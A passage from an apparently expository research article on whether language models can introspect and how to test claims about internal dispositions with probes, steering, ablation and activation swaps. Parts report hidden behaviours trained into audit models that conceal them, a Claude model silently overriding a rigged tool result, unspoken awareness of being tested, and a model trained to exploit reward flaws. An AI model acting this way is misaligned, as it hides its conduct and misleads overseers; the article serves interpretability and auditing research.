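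Results from open-weight models are similar, though not uniform. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. They often guessed "apple", which was also among the most common answers from a variant of Claude Opus 4 when Lindsey had injected nothing, so it is probably a default answer. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also makes models more likely to answer "yes" to irrelevant factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

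A model's denial can be misleading too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Qwen normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which the final layers weakened. After Qwen read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected also improved, carrying 1.05 bits of information out of a possible 3.17, up from 0.61. So the document did more than make Qwen say yes more often, but the result also shows how much a self-report can depend on what the model has just read.

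#### The heads that produce the report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a mechanism. The researchers showed a model ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not draw on its own earlier output, and they needed no judge model.

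| Model | Named the right position (chance 10%) | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between formats. When the team labelled the positions with digits in a shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of trials without one. Random vectors of the same length didn't work as injections, so the models were responding to more than the size of the disturbance.

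Patching revealed two groups of attention heads. About 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which one. To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

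This is strong evidence of an internal route from an altered activation to a report about it, at least for the concepts the team chose, the 300 that each model located best in earlier trials. Zou and colleagues disagree with Singh's team and argue that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words.

The critics' point matters for dispositions under any of the definitions. An anomaly detector responds to departures from normal processing, but a model's tendency to flatter users or recheck its arithmetic is part of its normal processing, so the detector may have nothing to respond to. A model could therefore detect an injected "bread" vector and still be unable to identify its own dispositions.

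### The closed-model reply

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of this research and reproduces the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He tests explanations that don't assume introspection, and examines the relationship between accurate answers and assistants' habit of denying that they have mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

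Defenders can reply that open models are the wrong ones to test. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments, and outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude because they don't have its weights. Shiller accepts that the most plausible candidates are closed models. But he argues that if ordinary explanations account for similar results in open models, researchers with special access have to show that their own results are different.

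Lindsey's check for a bias towards answering "yes" is a start, and the next step is to run Singh's comparison between altered inputs and altered activations on a current Claude model. Stronger models may not pass, since Lindsey found no strong relationship between a model's general ability and its success at detecting injections, apart from the two Opus models.

### From an eloquent description to a testable claim

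Suppose a model tells a user that a reflective process inside it questions every answer. The fluency of the description is no evidence, since the training text could supply all of it. The user can still turn it into a forecast and test it:

1. Ask for a rate under stated conditions. For example, the model might predict that it will recheck a wrong sum in its own reply, without prompting, in seven cases out of ten.
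2. Ask the same model about AI assistants in general, and ask another model about itself. If they all say seven, the description contains nothing specific to this model.
3. Run the test in new conversations that don't include the description, because a model may act in keeping with what it has just written. Include correct sums as well, to count false alarms.
4. Compare the forecasts with the results.

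A successful forecast would support a claim about behaviour, but testing a claim about a process inside the model requires access to its activations. A researcher would have to alter a candidate state and see whether the rechecking changes (the next section sets out the standards for such a test). If the model's description of itself also changes, the description depends on that state. If the model rechecks less but describes itself as before, the description was not a report of the state that drives the behaviour.

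## How to test a claim that a model has an internal disposition

Suppose a research team announces that a model has a disposition to check its own arithmetic, carried by direction *v* at layer *L*. The announcement makes one claim about behaviour and another about a mechanism. The model could have the disposition while *v* has nothing to do with it, so the team has to test both. (All numbers for this imaginary model are illustrative.)

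The word "check" also needs a narrower definition. A model that recalculates every sum has a habit of checking, but it doesn't need an internal signal of errors to do this. A more specific claim to test is that the model rechecks its sums more often when they are wrong.

### Writing down what would count as failure

Researchers who try enough layers, strengths and prompts will usually find some combination at which a direction seems to work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) therefore argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

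| Test | Prediction | The claim fails if (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with reflective words banned | The model rechecks wrong sums more often than right ones | The difference is under 20 percentage points |
| Probe on new subjects and personas | Projections on *v* are higher after wrong sums | The AUROC is under 0.75 in any of them |
| Ablation | The model rechecks fewer wrong sums | Rechecks fall by less than half |
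| Steering | Adding *v* increases rechecks and subtracting it reduces them | Either change is under 15 points |
| Swapping between runs | The model rechecks if the swapped-in value comes from a wrong sum | Under 75% of swaps have the predicted effect |

The team should also divide its problems into three sets: one for finding *v*, one for choosing details such as the layer, and one used only once, for the final test. An effect seen on the second set may not hold on the third. In *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), removing a direction from Llama-3.2-1B had a small but statistically clear effect on the problems used to choose the design, but on the final set the estimate had the opposite sign and was indistinguishable from zero.

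### Measuring the behaviour

The team stops the model just after it has written a sum, replaces some of the correct answers with wrong ones and lets it continue. The errors should be in the model's own reply, because Tsui found that models correct the same error far more often when it is in a user's message. The solution should also be unfinished, so that the model can't just end its turn.

Then the team repeats the experiment with "wait", "hmm", "actually" and similar words blocked. It counts a recheck whenever the model recalculates or changes the sum, however it words this. Two models might give these results:

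| Model and condition (illustrative) | Wrong sums rechecked | Right sums rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, all words allowed | 62% | 15% |
| Model A, reflective words banned | 51% | 12% |
| Model B, all words allowed | 60% | 57% |
| Model B, reflective words banned | 6% | 5% |

Model A responds to errors and mostly doesn't need the words. Model B writes "Wait" and repeats the sum about equally often in both cases, so its behaviour fits a learned style. The fall under the ban wouldn't be enough to show this, because a copied word can still help cause a check. The team should also ban some equally common but unrelated words to see how much any ban disturbs the model.

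Some of the errors should be ones the model made itself, though these are harder to collect, because models seem to catch planted errors more easily.

### Finding a direction that isn't just wording

If the wrong sums contain different numbers from the right ones, a probe can learn the numbers. The team can prevent this by building its examples in groups of four:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
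|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 75 |
| 37 + 38 | 75 | 85 |

Each question and each answer appears once in a right sum and once in a wrong one, so neither alone is enough to predict the label. The team records the activation at the last token of the answer, before the model responds, and defines *v* as the difference between the mean activations for wrong and right sums.

To tell whether the direction *v* represents the error or the coming recheck, the team needs examples of errors that the model leaves alone and of correct sums that it rechecks. If the projection onto *v* is as high for errors the model leaves alone as for errors it rechecks, *v* represents the error, and something else determines whether the model rechecks it.

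Next, the team fixes the direction *v* and tests it on new material, such as subtraction, invoices and recipe quantities, and on personas such as the careless pirate. The team must not refit *v* for each test, because a new probe might succeed with a different direction every time. A suitable control task shows how much the probe could have learned by itself.

### Steering and ablation with fair controls

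The change should be about as large as the natural difference between runs with right and wrong sums, given what Shih and colleagues found about oversized steering vectors. The team compares *v* with random directions of the same length and with −*v*. Steering with −*v* should make rechecks less common.

In an ablation test, removing a random control direction can change an activation much more or less than removing the tested direction *v*, even if the two vectors have equal length. If an activation has a projection of 5.0 on *v* and 0.5 on a random direction, removing *v* changes it ten times as much. In one of Eftekharizadeh's comparisons, ablating the random directions removed about 1.9 times as much as ablating the tested direction. Researchers should report the size of every edit and include controls that remove a similar amount.

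It should also give the model new sums while *v* is ablated. If the model now gets many of them wrong, it may be rechecking less just because the ablation has damaged it generally.

### Swapping activations between runs

The last test is a form of activation patching. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then add the third to the result. To test this, researchers choose a place in the network that might hold the sum of the first two numbers. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copy the activation at that place from the second run into the first. If the activation holds that sum, the network should now add 4 + 5 to 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

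If such swaps have the predicted effect for every pair of inputs, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. Changing a part of the network then has the same effect as changing the matching step of the procedure. Geiger and colleagues also tried this on a hard test of logical inference. A BERT-based model that scored 88% partly matched the logical procedure behind the test, while an older kind of network that scored 46% didn't match it at all.

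The claim about arithmetic implies a very simple procedure: a variable *E* records whether the last sum is wrong, and the model is more likely to recheck if it is. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended the method from whole groups of neurons to directions, which gives

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot \hat v\big]\,\hat v.$$

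Using the invented direction $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8) again, suppose the activation is (2, 1) after a correct sum and (7, 1) after a wrong one, so the projections are 2.0 and 5.0. Swapping the second projection into the first run gives (2, 1) + 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5.0. This should make the model more likely to recheck a correct sum, and the reverse swap should make it less likely to recheck a wrong one.

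The swap also tests a prediction that ordinary steering can't test as neatly. Suppose the base run contains 12 + 9 = 21 and the source run contains 47 + 38 = 75. If *v* only triggers rechecking, the model should recheck 12 + 9 and get 21 again. If it writes 85, the correct answer to the source problem, the swap has carried over content from that problem, so *v* does more than trigger rechecking.

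Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the procedure's. The team should count only pairs in which *E* differs. When *E* is the same, the output shouldn't change, so a swap that did nothing could still count as a match. The accuracy needn't be perfect, since *Causal Abstraction* allows a procedure to be only partly faithful to a network.

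#### The objection that the match is too easy

If a direction fails the test, a researcher might look for *E* with a more flexible map between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, so such a match is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

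Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose "Juana". The maps reached 100% accuracy, although the models couldn't do the task. An untrained model has no such algorithm, so the match evidently came from the map. The researchers acknowledge that their proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that it could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs.

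If a claim says that a disposition corresponds to one direction in a model's activations, there is little freedom in choosing the map between them. Requiring a linear map may also exclude few real representations, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too.

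Their argument resembles Makelov's, but it doesn't require a normally inactive part of the network. One direction may separate inputs by some property, while another direction, causally unrelated to the first, changes the output. A linear map can combine the two into what looks like a single feature. In a deliberately absurd test, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B favoured a singular or plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

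Their more worrying example concerns carrying the one in addition, which an established benchmark had proposed as a real feature. Inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 while a model adds 27 and 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that could produce such changes. Yet removing that subspace lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.1% on average. Llama apparently depends little on this subspace for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

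The maps in *Parasite Features* were slightly more flexible than a single direction, and a plain rotation couldn't reproduce the carry. The paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so *v* is less likely to mislead but still could. For example, *v* could combine a direction that registers wrong sums with another that causes rechecks only when a user asks for them. Swaps along *v* would then succeed even though the model never connects wrong sums to rechecking by itself.

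Ablation is the main protection against mistaking a parasite for a genuine feature, since removing a parasite should hardly affect the model's ordinary rechecks. The team can also move activations along *v* in small steps and see where the behaviour changes. For the genuine feature that the paper examined, the two kinds of input lay on opposite sides of the change, while for the parasites both lay in a region where the behaviour stayed the same.

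### A control with scrambled labels

Random directions are a weak control because they aren't fitted to any data. Eftekharizadeh proposes a stricter control, which runs the same fitting procedure on the same data with the labels scrambled. For the arithmetic claim, the team would randomly choose which sum in each pair counts as "wrong", then compute a new direction $v_0$. This direction contains no consistent information about errors, but it still reflects whatever else varies between the examples.

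Eftekharizadeh developed the standard to study explanations. A sentence reporting that an expert favoured a particular wrong option made three models 64–68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's later explanation drew on its internal record of this cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction for the cue fitted new examples very well (R² = 0.95). Removing it had a larger effect on the explanation than removing a random direction, so the claim would have passed a test with only that control. But removing the scrambled direction, with edits of similar size, reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

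The standard compares the two effects as a ratio,

$$R = \frac{|\text{effect of } v_0|}{|\text{effect of } v|},$$

and sets three conditions. The effect of *v* must be statistically distinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for *R* must be below 0.5. And the effect of $v_0$ must lie within 0.10 of zero, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue.

Suppose swapping along *v* raises the share of correct sums that the model rechecks by 45 percentage points, from 12% to 57%. If the scrambled direction raises it by 9 points, *R* is 9/45 = 0.2 and the claim probably passes. If the scrambled direction raises it by 36 points, *R* is 36/45 = 0.8 and the claim fails.

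Copying in whole activations needs a similar comparison. In one of Eftekharizadeh's tests, inserting an activation from a run with the same cue moved the measure by 0.194, and inserting one from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting any activation, whatever its cue. The arithmetic team should therefore also copy activations between two runs with correct sums, which shouldn't cause rechecks.

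The standard sets no minimum effect size. Llama-3.2-1B met all three conditions in the swapping test with an effect of 0.00047, or about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue. Its edits along the cue direction were also roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction, which Eftekharizadeh reports as a reason for doubt. The third condition ruled nothing out, since no edit along the cue direction in the study had an effect above 0.003 and every control passed easily. Someone who claims to have found what carries a disposition should have to show a large effect, so the thresholds set at the start include minimum effect sizes.

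Swaps along $v_0$ will usually be smaller than swaps along *v*, because right and wrong sums differ less along $v_0$. The team should run the control at its natural size and again scaled up to match the swaps along *v*. If *v* still fails, the result is "not established". The model might use another direction, another layer or several tokens together.

### Trying the plan on models with a known disposition

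Even a careful test plan may be too lenient or too strict. Researchers can't tell which by trying it on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether that model has the disposition. They can instead train models to have a known disposition and see whether the tests find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a large scale for auditing, the search for hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from documents that described it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

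| Tools given to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and fixed openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three middle rows, another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

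Tools that use activations helped mainly with models trained on documents. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. This matters for the arithmetic team because a model probably learns a habit of checking from demonstrations, and a method that works on document-trained models might miss it.

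Sheshadri and colleagues measured whether an investigator could name a behaviour, which is easier than showing what encodes it in the model. To calibrate the plan, the team could train some copies of its model to recheck wrong sums, some to write "Wait, let me check" at random and repeat the sum, and some on unrelated text. People who don't know how each copy was trained would then run every test. If the tests detect a trigger for checking in the copies that write "Wait" at random, the plan's thresholds are too low. Training a behaviour into a model doesn't reveal which direction encodes it, so this method calibrates conclusions about the mechanism only indirectly.

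### Reading activations as text

All of these tests need a candidate direction, and the team may have no good idea where to look. Natural language autoencoders, the paired models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to put Claude's activations into words, can suggest one. The copy that writes the description, called the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word. Training rewards it and the second copy, the reconstructor, for reducing

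$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. The trained pairs account for 60–80% of the variance in activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This training gives the descriptions a sensible style, but it may also teach the verbaliser to write what sounds plausible.

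A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict or using any reflective wording. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. References to the discrepancy appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer. A separate method, which traces how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

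In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, even before any obvious cue in the message. This helped the team find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

The method mentioned earlier flagged Claude's awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. This is a concern for the arithmetic team, because a series of sums with planted errors looks very much like a test. If the model is more careful when it suspects one, the measured rate of rechecking will be too high.

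The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The descriptions also vary by layer. In a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system, descriptions from just before the middle layer revealed this motive, while those from a later layer included only individual habits.

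The verbaliser is itself a language model that can add, which creates a more specific problem for the claim about checking. If an activation contains 47, 38 and 75, the verbaliser might work out that the sum is wrong and describe an error that the original model never detected. A description such as "notices a mistake in the addition" is therefore a reason to look for a direction at that token, and the direction still has to pass the other tests. Researchers can also edit the description, turn both versions back into activations and steer with the difference. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that secretly rewarded even numbers, Claude more often gave the odd numbers the user had asked for.

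### From results to conclusions

The results may support the claim about behaviour but not the claim about *v*. If the model rechecks wrong sums in every setting but removing *v* changes nothing, the model has the disposition, and the team hasn't found what produces it. "Decodable only" in the table means that these tests found no evidence that the model uses *v*. The model may still use *v* in a way the intervention didn't detect.

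| Test | Style only | Decodable only | Causal trigger in one setting | General disposition carried by *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks with reflective words banned | Rare, and no more common after errors | Any pattern | More common after errors in the setting tested | More common after errors across subjects and personas |
| Probe along *v* | Predicts "Wait" but not errors once wording is matched | Detects errors and beats its controls | Detects errors in that setting | The same *v* detects errors in every setting |
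| Steering at natural size | Changes the wording at most | No more effect than the controls | Changes rechecking in that setting | Changes rechecking in every setting |
| Ablation | Removes the wording at most | No more effect than the controls | Reduces rechecks in that setting | Reduces rechecks in every setting |
| Swaps between right and wrong sums | No change in rechecking | No more effect than scrambled labels | Predicted changes in that setting, well above scrambled labels | Predicted changes in every setting, well above scrambled labels |
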